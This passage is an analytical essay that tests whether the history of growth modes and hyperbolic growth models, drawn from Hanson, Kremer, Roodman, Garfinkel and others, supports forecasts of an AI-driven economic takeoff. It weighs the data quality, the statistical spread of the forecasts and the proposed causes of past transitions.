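Hanson's own account of how growth modes begin offers another check on the two-week figure. He argues that a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, and that it grows from the start at roughly the rate the whole economy will later reach. For example, the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. In 2000, his candidate for the next mode was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years. If hardware followed the same pattern as the journals, the whole economy would come to double every one to two years, dozens of times slower than the forecast.

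### How precise is the forecast?

Three numbers that happen to lie close together look like strong evidence, but three draws reveal little about how widely a fourth could fall. Hanson gives no margin of error. The intervals in this part of the section are not in the paper. They come from applying a textbook formula to its figures. If the speed-ups, measured in doublings, are independent draws from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next one is

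mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of past draws, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the spread. The value of t is 3.18 for four draws, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two.

For the three-mode model, the mean is 7.47 and s is 0.38, so the interval is 7.47 ± 1.88 doublings. Growth would speed up by a factor of 48 to 650, and the next doubling time would be between about 3.5 days and 7 weeks. For the four-exponential model, the mean is 5.28 and s is 2.88, so the interval is 5.28 ± 10.26 doublings. Starting from a doubling time of 15 years, the next would be between about 3 hours and about 480 years. The upper end implies far slower growth than today's because the formula allows for a slowdown.

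The two intervals describe the same history, but they differ so much because the models divide industrialization differently. One model treats it as a single jump of 7.2 doublings, close in size to the other two jumps, but this requires an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which has never been observed. The other ends with the observed doubling time of 15 years and splits the change into jumps of 3.9 and 1.9 doublings, which makes the sizes of past jumps look erratic. Because the scale is logarithmic, a spread of 1.88 doublings is a factor of about 4 in either direction, while a spread of 10.26 doublings is a factor of more than 1,200.

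Small changes to the inputs have large effects too, as the next table shows.

| Past speed-ups used | In doublings | Central forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three modes, as fitted | 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 13 days | 3.5 days to 7 weeks |
| The same, if foragers really doubled twice as fast | 8.3, 6.9, 7.2 | 13 days | 1 day to 5 months |
| The same as fitted, without animal brains | 7.9, 7.2 | 12 days | 1.5 hours to 7 years |
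| Four exponentials, as fitted | 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 5 months | 3 hours to 480 years |
| The same, with the last two jumps merged | 7.2, 8.1, 5.8 | 6 weeks | 19 hours to 6 years |

The third row matters most. If the size of animal brains doesn't belong in a series on economic output, only two transitions remain, and the forecast ranges from an hour and a half to seven years. The second row shows that an error in one doubling time raises one speed-up and lowers another. Neighbouring speed-ups are therefore not really independent, although the formula treats them as if they were.

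All five intervals rest on the assumption that another, similar transition will come. They don't show how likely that transition is or whether AI would cause it.

### The date

Hanson's count of doublings rests on the same assumption, applied to growth within modes. In the three-mode model, the economy had doubled more than 9.2 times in the industrial mode by 2000, compared with 7.6 times in the farming mode and 8.9 in the foraging mode. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as farming or foraging, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996, respectively. Using the count for animal brains instead gives 2072.

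Industry could add nine doublings before it became the larger mode because of how the formula combines modes. Simply adding two modes of equal size would give a total twice as large as either. With a = 0.094, the formula gives a total 2^(1/0.094), or about 1,600, times as large as either, which is more than ten doublings. The model therefore attributes a large amount of growth to the combination of old and new modes long before the new one takes over.

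Hanson then tries a different count, the number of times a mode's own term doubles while it is the largest. The industry term becomes the largest in 2020 and doubles every 6.3 years, so 7.6 doublings take about 48 years and 8.9 take about 56. This moves the predicted transition to 2067 or 2075, or to 2120 using the figure for brains. With the original way of counting, the four-exponential model gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

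A transition can therefore be decades overdue by one reasonable measure of how long a growth mode lasts and decades away by another. The data cannot settle which measure is right, so choosing between them would require a theory of what ends a growth mode. Someone who switches to the second measure because the dates from the first have passed is choosing it in response to a failed forecast, which makes the new date weaker evidence than it looks.

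### Checks against later growth

Hanson tested the models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the twentieth century with what happened. Output grew 37-fold. The four-exponential model predicted 35-fold growth. The three-mode model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition at about 2060 instead of 2020. The three-mode model's estimate of industry's eventual doubling time barely changed, from 6.4 years with the shorter series to 6.3 with the full one. Hanson concludes that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

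The result is a problem for the two-week forecast, because the model that did better in the test is the one whose past speed-ups vary so much that they hardly constrain the next one. The industrial transition was also well under way by 1900, so the test measures how well the curves extend a change that has already begun. The AI forecast depends instead on whether earlier jumps predict the size and date of a jump that hasn't started.

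A rough test is to imagine what someone in 1700 would have forecast from Hanson's estimates for brains, foraging and farming. The earlier speed-ups of 7.3 and 7.9 doublings would have led them to expect a doubling time of four to six years, which is near the fitted value for industry but about a third of the 15 years observed. Their forecast of the date would have been much less accurate. If farming had lasted for 8.9 doublings, as foraging did, industry would have arrived around AD 3200, and if it had lasted for 16, around AD 9700. The AD 3200 error is less serious than it sounds, because farming lasted only 1.3 fewer doublings than foraging. That difference is about 1,200 years at farming's growth rate but 20 years at today's.

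More recent data, which Hanson did not have, provide a test of his models. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. The published parameters of the four-exponential model imply about 2.4-fold growth over that period, and those of the three-mode model imply about 2.7-fold growth. The comparison is approximate because Hanson fitted his models to a different data series. Still, the three-mode model implies that growth was speeding up in these years toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, whereas the observed doubling took 19 years.

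That shortfall changes the forecast. If industry's true doubling time is 19 years, the last speed-up was 5.6 doublings rather than 7.2. The central forecast for the next mode's doubling time is then about two months, with a 95% interval from just under a day to more than nine years. Even a nine-year doubling time would be a marked acceleration, so someone who treats the modes as exchangeable can still expect one. But the three speed-ups now agree much less closely, and it was their agreement that made the forecast look precise.

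### How firmly Hanson holds it

Hanson's forecast has changed over time, and so has his confidence in it. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, posted to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) wrote that the economy "may" enter a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. In a March 2000 message headed *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he described the revised paper as one "wherein I basically predict a 'singularity' in the next century". In the May text, he finds it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change is likely, if one takes the growth modes seriously and expects the next transition to resemble the old ones. In the later abstract, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, although the doubling time is now "in days, not years".

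The size of the last speed-up also depends on when the transition ends. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* gives a 60-fold speed-up over farming, which rises to 150-fold if the transition continues until the economy doubles about every six years.

A later post on Overcoming Bias restates the claim that transitions are similarly sudden and change the growth rate to a similar degree. Readers there objected that Hanson had chosen the test after seeing the data, and that "within a century or so" is too vague to be proven wrong while anyone who might remember the prediction is alive. One wondered whether the people who estimated early world output had already assumed exponential growth. This worry is fair for the foraging period but weaker for the last two centuries, where the records are much better.

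"Weakly suggests" seems about right for the existence of a faster growth mode but too strong for a doubling time in days. Hanson's posts from September and October 2026 deal mostly with morality and with cultural drift, by which he means change in a culture's norms that no feedback corrects. In one, he warns that, without new ways to drive adaptation, civilizations may keep "falling and rising indefinitely". The growth-mode method cannot predict such a fall because every past transition in its sample is a speed-up, so extrapolating from them, as Hanson did in 2000, will always give another speed-up.

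## Were the transitions separate events or one accelerating process?

Hanson's method treats the farming and industrial revolutions as separate events. On a rival view, they were part of a single process: larger economies grow faster, so growth has been accelerating since prehistory, and the revolutions are just the periods when the acceleration is easiest to see. Anyone who argues by analogy from these revolutions to AI needs to know which view is right. If they were separate events, AI might be a third, and the argument depends on what the first two had in common. If there was only one process, there is no separate past event to compare AI with, and the question becomes whether that process is still continuing.

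### A growth rate that rises with size

One equation expresses the single-process view:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the world economy (or of its population), s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. When B is 0, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. When B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. When B is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises less than proportionally with size. For example, at a B of 0.55, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

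Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth, meaning a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so even infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. The table shows this for an economy whose next doubling will take 20 years.

| B | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Years until the curve reaches infinity |
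|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | never |
| 0.1 | 93% | about 300 |
| 0.55 | 68% | 63 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 |

A shortcut for the last column is to calculate the time left as 1 / (B × g), where g is the growth rate at the start.

Real output cannot become infinite. Roodman cites Johansen and Sornette, who regard an infinity in a model as a sign that a factor it omits is about to matter. An omitted factor did come to matter for the best-known forecast made with this equation.

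### The doomsday equation

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. They found a B of about 1 and a curve that went to infinity in late 2026. Their paper in *Science* was titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The exact day was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

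When B is 1, population doubles each time the number of years remaining halves. Starting from the roughly 3 billion people alive in 1960, that means about 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. According to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), the forecast beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. A bibliography by Umpleby lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993, and on the predicted doomsday date it was a little over 8 billion.

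Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which urged the world to halve its birth rate. The global rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. The process stopped because a larger and more productive population no longer led to more births, a change that neither two thousand years of data nor thirty years of successful forecasts had shown was coming.

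### From population to output

The economist Michael Kremer used the same equation in 1993 to test a theory in which larger populations produce more ideas. He assembled population estimates going back a million years and checked whether growth from each date to the next was faster when the starting population was larger. For data up to 1960, just before fertility began to fall worldwide, his estimate of B was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

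Roodman's 2020 paper applies the equation to gross world product and adds random shocks. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so the model produces a range of possible histories. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which is eleven standard errors above zero, the value for exponential growth. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

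Roodman does not take the prediction of infinite output literally, since it conflicts with the laws of physics. He suggests that output may still increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy may collapse. When he adds to the model a stock of natural resources that production uses up, growth toward infinity exhausts the stock and output falls to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

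The model also fits the most important period poorly. Fitted only to data up to 1700, it gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of output as high as 1820's. One such error would be unremarkable, but the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are progressively higher in the model's predicted ranges, and those since 1960 are progressively lower. Independent shocks should not produce such a pattern. Roodman concedes that the accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

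The recent shortfall also pushes the predicted explosion later. If we ignore the shocks, an explosion 28 years after 2019 with a B of 0.55 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7% a year, and putting that rate into the shortcut formula moves the explosion to around 2070. The model does much worse with output per person, for which its median simulated path reaches infinity before 6600 BC.

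### Garfinkel, Roodman and Christiano

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel finds very little support for a strong version of the single-process view, in which the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Both views accept that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, so the evidence for a long process has to come from acceleration before then. Garfinkel tests for this by fitting population estimates up to 1700 to an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power B. The confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for no acceleration.

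Garfinkel also doubts that one equation could describe such different economies. Nomadic foragers could accumulate little capital. Farmers' output grew as they cleared land, acquired draught animals and spread better crops, while industrial economies have had fossil fuels and organised research. He thinks it at least as likely that growth went through a phase change, as water does when it boils.

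Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0, because any positive value leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this. His interval rules out 1, but it includes 0 and comes close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55, so it cannot show whether B is above 0. Roodman also complained that few people in this debate state what kind of errors their curve allows, even though every curve fits if the errors can take any size or pattern.

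The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in comments on the essay, agreed that the early data are poor but drew a different conclusion. The argument that growth accelerated before industrialization starts from an estimate that population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have been slower earlier on. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a believable hundredfold increase. An error of about a factor of two in the AD 1 estimate is therefore enough to remove the evidence for acceleration.

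Christiano thinks that without that evidence, people return to their prior beliefs, which should favour continuous acceleration because a history with separate jumps needs more adjustable parameters. Garfinkel gives the accounts of economic historians at least as much weight as simplicity. He also warns that when the growth rate of anything has recently risen, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits, but usually there was only a change of phase, and extending the hyperbola gives bad predictions.

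Christiano and Garfinkel disagree more about the past than about the future. Christiano's answer to whether historical trends imply a takeoff soon is "maybe, maybe not". Garfinkel thinks that even someone convinced the transitions were separate events should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though he gives no date for it.

### What the early figures are made of

Both sides rely on estimates rather than measurements. Roodman calculates early output by multiplying population by income per person, which he sets at a subsistence level of $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier. For later dates that have a population estimate but no income estimate, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, a period that includes the Black Death, although historians think that average incomes in Europe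 rose after it. Growth in early output therefore mostly reflects growth in estimated population.

Those population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because scholars copied and adjusted each other's figures. Garfinkel traced Kremer's numbers for dates between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Some estimates come from judgements about how many people a given kind of farming could feed. If a scholar assumed that population grew slowly at first and then gradually faster, an equation fitted to the resulting estimates will reproduce that pattern and seem to confirm the assumption.

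The figures for foragers are worse. Roodman checked the source of Hanson's early estimate of half a million people and found that it multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to the source's author, the author readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake. The corrected figure may be no better, since it would mean more people then than at the start of farming. But the error is one more reason to doubt Hanson's forager doubling time.

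Roodman tested how much such errors matter. He lowered all the estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, by nearly two thirds for the oldest, and then raised them in the same way. B ranged only from 0.49 to 0.62, and the median explosion year from 2050 to 2043. This is good evidence that his result does not depend on the early figures being right on average. The test doesn't cover estimates that are too high at one date and too low at the next, which could create or hide an acceleration within the farming period.

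Another, simpler reason B barely moves is that ancient growth was very slow and modern growth is fast, whatever the exact figures, and that contrast alone makes B positive. Two abrupt jumps between constant growth rates would also make B positive. In Hanson's history, output doubled about eight times between the middle of the foraging period and the middle of the farming period, while the growth rate rose 250-fold, which is also about eight doublings. Fitting the equation to those two points gives a B of about 1, even though growth in that history never accelerates within a mode. A positive B for the whole record is therefore weak evidence against separate events.

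### Where the records are better

England has usable records of wages and population from the Middle Ages onwards. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) use these records to estimate productivity, allowing for the effect of plagues on wages. They find no productivity growth between 1250 and 1600. Productivity then grew by 2% per decade until 1800, and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. At those rates, it would double in about 350 years and 140 years respectively.

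Three and a half centuries of no growth are hard to reconcile with a smooth acceleration, although a worldwide process could have continued while one country stood still. A sudden Industrial Revolution doesn't fit the dates well either, because growth began more than a century before the factories and then stepped up. In the 2021 working paper, Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the increase in output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land in production rather than to faster productivity growth. Total output can therefore accelerate sharply while productivity growth changes much less, and a curve fitted to output alone cannot show how much productivity growth changed.

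The modern record raises a different doubt. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by constant amounts. Economists usually assume that it grows by a constant percentage. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only about 1% once productivity reached 2.5. In the equation above, constant additions correspond to a B of −1, so the growth rate falls as the level rises.

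Jones and colleagues tested this by having each model forecast productivity ten years ahead. They began by giving the usual model 90% of the weight, but American data from 1890 to 2022 shifted nearly all the weight to the additive model. In a sample of 23 countries since 1950, the usual model's forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. They acknowledge they cannot rule out models that curve upwards more gently than the exponential.

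These data start too late to cover pre-industrial growth. Total output also depends on labour and capital, so its growth can speed up while productivity rises steadily, if those inputs multiply quickly enough. But productivity at the technological frontier has shown no sign of hyperbolic growth over the past ninety years. In the 1930s, however, its yearly increase roughly tripled, a jump that neither model could have forecast from earlier data.

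### How many cases are there?

If the transitions were all part of one accelerating process, history gives us only one case of it. Roodman's preferred series has 36 observations, but they all come from the same history, and each starts where the last one ended. Separate regional histories would make a better test, but Roodman considered using them and found the data inadequate, because Eurasia dominates the world total throughout and the record for the Americas before European contact is too short and uncertain.

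Farming began separately in several places, including the Middle East, China and Mexico. Garfinkel's essay collects studies that estimate past populations from radiocarbon dates at archaeological sites. These studies show bursts of growth in different regions at different times, and they generally link each burst to the start of intensive agriculture. Roodman calls this his favourite part of the essay because it suggests that farming sped up growth repeatedly. Christiano asked whether anyone had defined "intensive agriculture" independently of the growth it was supposed to explain, and Garfinkel did not know. The link is circular if archaeologists dated the start of intensive agriculture by looking for the rise in population.

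Even if the link is sound, the separate origins of farming are all cases of one kind of transition. They strengthen the claim that farming raises growth but are weak evidence about whether a different new technology would. Industry began only once. Japan and South Korea industrialized later by adopting methods from elsewhere, so their experience is evidence about how industry spreads, not about how a new growth mode starts. That leaves two cases for the general claim that a major new way of producing things speeds up growth, and they aren't independent, because industry could not have happened without the towns and large populations that farming supplied.

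The estimated chance of a third transition, based on the first two, depends on whether we count time in doublings of output or in years. One participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay described this as the underlying disagreement. By Hanson's counts, output has doubled about 26 times since foraging began, with two transitions, or one for every 13 doublings. If output keeps doubling about every 19 years, that rate gives roughly a one in three chance of another transition in the next century. Counting in years gives two transitions in two million years, or a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Doublings seem the better unit, because far more happens in a modern century than in a prehistoric one. But if every doubling has the same chance of bringing a transition, transitions come more often as growth speeds up, which is most of the single-process view.

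## Which causes of the past transitions would AI have to share?

The transitions to farming and industry can inform a forecast about AI only if whatever sped up growth then could do so again. That holds whether they were two events or parts of one long acceleration. Economists and historians have proposed many explanations. Some are general enough to apply to AI almost unchanged, such as the theory that larger populations have more ideas. Others are specific to a time and place, such as those based on the price of coal in eighteenth-century Britain. Most explain one transition better than the other.

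### More people, more ideas

An idea differs from a plough in that any number of people can use it at once. Inventing the wheel takes the same effort whether a thousand people will use it or a billion. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population ten times as large will come up with ten times as many inventions, and each person can benefit from all of them.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a theory of history on this. More people improve technology faster, and better technology lets the same land feed more people:

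growth rate of technology = g × p

growth rate of population = growth rate of technology ÷ (1 − a)

p is the population, g measures how inventive the average person is, and a is the percentage by which output rises when 1% more people work the same land. If a is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people. Together the two equations make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with a B of 1.

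A good fit to world population cannot show that ideas caused the growth, so Kremer also compared places that had no contact. Around 10,000 BC the ice sheets melted, and the rising sea cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. The theory predicts that the larger regions, which started with more people, advanced faster.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
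|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

In 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, then Australia, where people hunted and gathered, and then Tasmania, where people lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang. If land area had nothing to do with technology, the two rankings would match by chance only 1 time in 24. Adding tiny Flinders Island, whose last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, lowers that chance to 1 in 120.

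The comparison is weaker evidence than those odds suggest. A larger landmass also has more climates and more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, and four regions are too few to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of having more inventors. The model also predicts the size of the differences in population density poorly. When Kremer set it to reproduce the Old World's density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate. This fit also required assuming that people were about six times as inventive as the world population figures imply. Errors in the early data could account for some of these mismatches.

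Tasmania may also be evidence for a different mechanism, the loss of skills in small populations. Its people once made bone tools and later lost the ability. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) reports the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's explanation that the island's population at some point fell too low to pass complex skills from one generation to the next. Tasmania is an extreme case, since Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* calls its isolation the longest in recorded human experience. The claim that small groups lose skills is also different from the claim that large groups invent more, and it has little bearing on AI, because a stored program doesn't disappear when the last person who understands it dies. Without the two small islands, three regions remain, and the odds of a chance match are 1 in 6.

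The theory also explains the long rise in population better than it explains industry. In 1750 China had about 225 million people, India 175 million and Europe 140 million, while England, where the Industrial Revolution began, had around 6 million. Kremer answers that regions in contact share their inventions, so the theory applies to the world as a whole and doesn't predict which country would lead. That is reasonable, but it leaves the Industrial Revolution largely unexplained. The data show some sign of a break around 1800, and Kremer thinks it plausible that people became more inventive at about that time, but the theory takes inventiveness as given and so doesn't explain why it would have risen.

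English records suggest that the other half of the loop, from income to population, was weak. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population took between 115 and 356 years to recover halfway, depending on assumptions about days worked. A loop this slow could still shape ten thousand years of farming but could hardly start a transformation within a few generations.

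### Why the acceleration stopped

The loop also explains why it ended. As technology improves faster, population eventually can't keep up, because there is a limit to how quickly people can have children. The extra output then raises incomes. Higher incomes lead to more surviving children when people are poor, but to fewer when they are rich, since parents' time is worth more and educating each child pays better. Bouscasse and colleagues date this reversal to the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and suggest that women's greater bargaining power in marriage also contributed. *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700-1870* (2009) notes that without such a reversal, everything in the model would explode. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s.

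This explains the change in population growth, but technology could have kept accelerating because the number of people was still rising. Kremer explains why it didn't with a modification from the economist Charles Jones. If each advance makes the next proportional improvement harder to find, technology's growth rate eventually depends on how fast the population grows, not on how large it is. Kremer assumes that technology grows by 2% a year and population by 1% in the countries that do most of the research. From these figures, he estimates that technology grows twice as fast as population in the long run. If the population stopped growing, technological progress would nearly stop too, unless a rising share of people went into research.

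The calculation used the two percentages as inputs, so its match with modern growth does not test it. Alternatively, industry may have simply moved the economy to a faster steady growth rate, with no continuing acceleration for falling births to stop. The difference matters for AI because removing the obstacle of falling births should restart the acceleration if they ended it, but not if growth was never going to keep accelerating.

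### Would AI restore the link?

In a farming economy, extra output supported a larger population, which meant more workers and more inventors. Rich economies turn extra output into machines instead, but still need people to run and improve them. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output could again add workers. Hadshar and Davidson's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a scenario in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. If the same systems also did research, extra output would add both workers and inventors, as it did in farming economies.

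The new link could work much faster than the old one. A child takes most of two decades to become a worker, whereas a company can turn revenue into working computers in a year or two. This difference favours faster growth and makes the historical speed of the loop a poor guide to its future speed.

But machines have helped make other machines since the nineteenth century, and output per person in the United States still grew at a steady 2% a year. People still had to design, build, operate or repair each new machine. The argument therefore depends on AI removing the need for people almost everywhere, including in research and robot building. If some essential tasks still require people, the number of people limits growth. How much it limits growth depends on the bottlenecks that formal models try to capture.

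A second weakness is that adding AI researchers might not increase the supply of ideas as adding people did. The theory treats each person as a separate chance of an invention, but a thousand copies of one AI system share the same training and may try the same things. Kremer allows that a larger population may waste more effort on duplication, but people differ from one another far more than copies do. On the other hand, copies could pass on what they learn more easily than people can. We can't tell from the history of human populations how these effects would balance. If AI made the number of researchers grow by 10% a year, the two-to-one ratio would imply technological growth of 20%, but that ratio comes from populations growing at about 1%.

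The old link also broke because people made different choices once they were richer, and the new link could break for a similar reason. Investors choose each year whether to spend on more chips and power stations, and they will do so only while they expect to sell what these produce. Governments can also limit construction.

### Escape from a fixed input

Another explanation of industry is that production came to depend less on land. When an economy depends on something it can't make more of, adding workers and tools brings smaller and smaller gains. Bouscasse and colleagues measure this dependence with an exponent, the percentage by which output would rise with 1% more land. In England the exponent was 0.54 before 1760, so doubling workers and capital on the same land would have raised output by about 38%. By 1860 it had fallen to 0.29, and the same doubling would have raised output by about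 64%.

Steam power probably made land less important to production. Horses need pasture and firewood needs forest, but a coal mine takes up little land. If economists assume that land stayed as important as before, English productivity seems to have grown by 16% a decade between 1800 and 1870, but the figure falls to 5% once they allow for land's decline. About two thirds of what had looked like general improvement in technology was therefore the result of depending less on land.

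The evidence that land became less important to England's economy is indirect but fairly convincing. After 1760 the population and capital stock grew very fast, which should have raised land rents sharply if land had still been essential, yet rents rose only modestly. Giedeman, who also lets the shares of land, labour and capital vary over the period, agrees that land's share fell but finds that labour's fell too. Bouscasse and colleagues find that labour became more important, with its exponent rising from 0.23 to 0.36. Anyone using the episode to predict how automation will affect wages first has to settle whether labour became more or less important.

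*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) explains how such an escape could happen suddenly without a sudden invention. In its model, people can produce the same good on farms, which need land, or in factories, which don't. Productivity in both improves at a steady rate. At first factories are so inefficient that nobody builds one. Suppose that making the good in a factory would initially cost five times as much as making it on a farm, and that this ratio falls by 0.5% a year. For about 320 years the falling ratio has no visible effect on output. Then factories become profitable, labour and capital move into them, and living standards begin to rise.

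Later figures fit the idea that land stopped mattering. British output per hour rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989 while the population grew fivefold, and the value of American farmland fell from 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990. Hansen and Prescott call the transition "inevitable" as long as productivity keeps improving. But that conclusion depends mostly on their assumption that factory methods improve, which they don't explain. Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) model a British economy that can use either wood or coal. They find that an industrial revolution isn't inevitable even when goods made with one fuel can easily replace goods made with the other, and that the outcome depends partly on how scarce wood is relative to coal.

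Farming fits this explanation less well, since it left people as dependent on land as ever, though it arguably removed a different limit. In comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano divides food into what people find, which nature limits, and what they make, which can keep growing. Total food therefore grows faster once farming supplies most of it. But after farming the economy still took about 900 years to double, because land soon became the new constraint. Removing a limit speeds up growth only until the economy reaches the next one, and the size of the jump depends on how far away that is.

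Labour is the input that grows slowly today. If AI could replace workers as coal replaced pasture and woodland, the economy could grow without waiting for more people. This is the closest match between AI and any past transition, because it matches a measured mechanism and not just a pattern in output. The critical difference is that labour does far more kinds of work than land did. Land was used mainly to grow food, fodder and fuel, and coal replaced much of the fodder and fuel. Workers do thousands of different things, from wiring houses to comforting patients, and customers may want a person for some of them, so the economy could still depend on those jobs even if AI took over most others.

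If the economy comes to depend less on labour, the share of income that goes to workers should eventually fall. That share has fallen only slightly in the 2020s, whereas land's exponent fell by almost half in a century. The small change is weak evidence against a coming transition, because in a model like Hansen and Prescott's a new method can be close to profitable without affecting economic totals. It would be more informative to know how much human labour goes into supplying AI, from chip factories to power stations, and whether that amount is falling per unit of work the AI does. If it isn't, the spread of AI would leave the economy about as dependent on people as it is now.

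### Knowledge that travels faster

Hanson proposes science as a possible cause of industrial growth. Before science, seeds and tools spread mainly from neighbour to neighbour. Afterwards, specialists who lived far apart could exchange knowledge about a single subject. The number of scientific journals doubled every 30 years in the century before about 1750 and every 15 years after that. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. These rates are close to the 15-year doubling time that the world economy later reached. Hanson says this coincidence suggests that science was the cause, "though only weakly".

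Even that may be generous. The journal figures come from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who knew that such growth could not last, according to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*. In the newer *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz use the references that scientific papers cite to estimate growth of under 1% a year until the mid-eighteenth century, 2–3% until the period between the world wars, and 8–9% from then until 2010. At 2–3%, a literature doubles every 23 to 35 years, not every 15. The method may exaggerate the acceleration, since scientists seldom cite very old work.

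The later figures are the bigger problem. If the growth rate of science sets the growth rate of the economy, the tripling in scientific growth after the 1920s and 1930s should have raised economic growth dramatically, but American output per person kept growing at about 2% a year. The internet later made it almost free to send a paper anywhere in the world, and growth didn't jump then either.

AI could spread knowledge even faster. One system can read far more than any scientist, and once it has learned something, every copy can have it. But these two precedents also sped up communication and no jump followed, so faster communication alone gives little reason to expect one. AI might also be able to act on knowledge, by running experiments or doing the work of engineers, but then the argument is again about replacing people.

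### Explanations that belong to Britain

Many historians think the Industrial Revolution needed conditions that only Britain had. Robert Allen argues that invention was uniquely profitable there because high wages and cheap coal made it worth replacing workers with machines. Kenneth Pomeranz stresses coal and Britain's access to land in the Americas. Joel Mokyr points to a culture that expected science to improve life. Douglass North and Barry Weingast point to the secure property rights that followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained power over the Crown.

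Historians have not agreed on any of these. Stern (2020) describes economists and historians as divided even on how much coal mattered. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that being near a coalfield made European cities grow faster, but only after 1750, which suggests that coal had little effect on growth without the steam engine. English productivity began to rise almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which counts against the revolution as the starting point. In a 2023 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues also detect no radical increase in growth straight after it. But the early rise in productivity is consistent with the Reformation, the spread of printing, the decline of feudalism and the growth of Atlantic trade, so the timing narrows the list of possible causes without identifying one.

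Allen's explanation applies best to AI. Wages are high throughout the rich world, so employers will buy a machine that can do a worker's job cheaply. But this incentive has existed for two centuries, and growth has been steady for most of that time. Only a sharp fall in the cost of replacing workers would be new, and British coal prices are not evidence about whether AI will cause one.

The cultural and institutional explanations of past transitions are almost no use for forecasting AI takeoff. Rich countries already have organised science and secure property, so these give no reason to expect another jump in growth, though AI-driven growth may depend on them.

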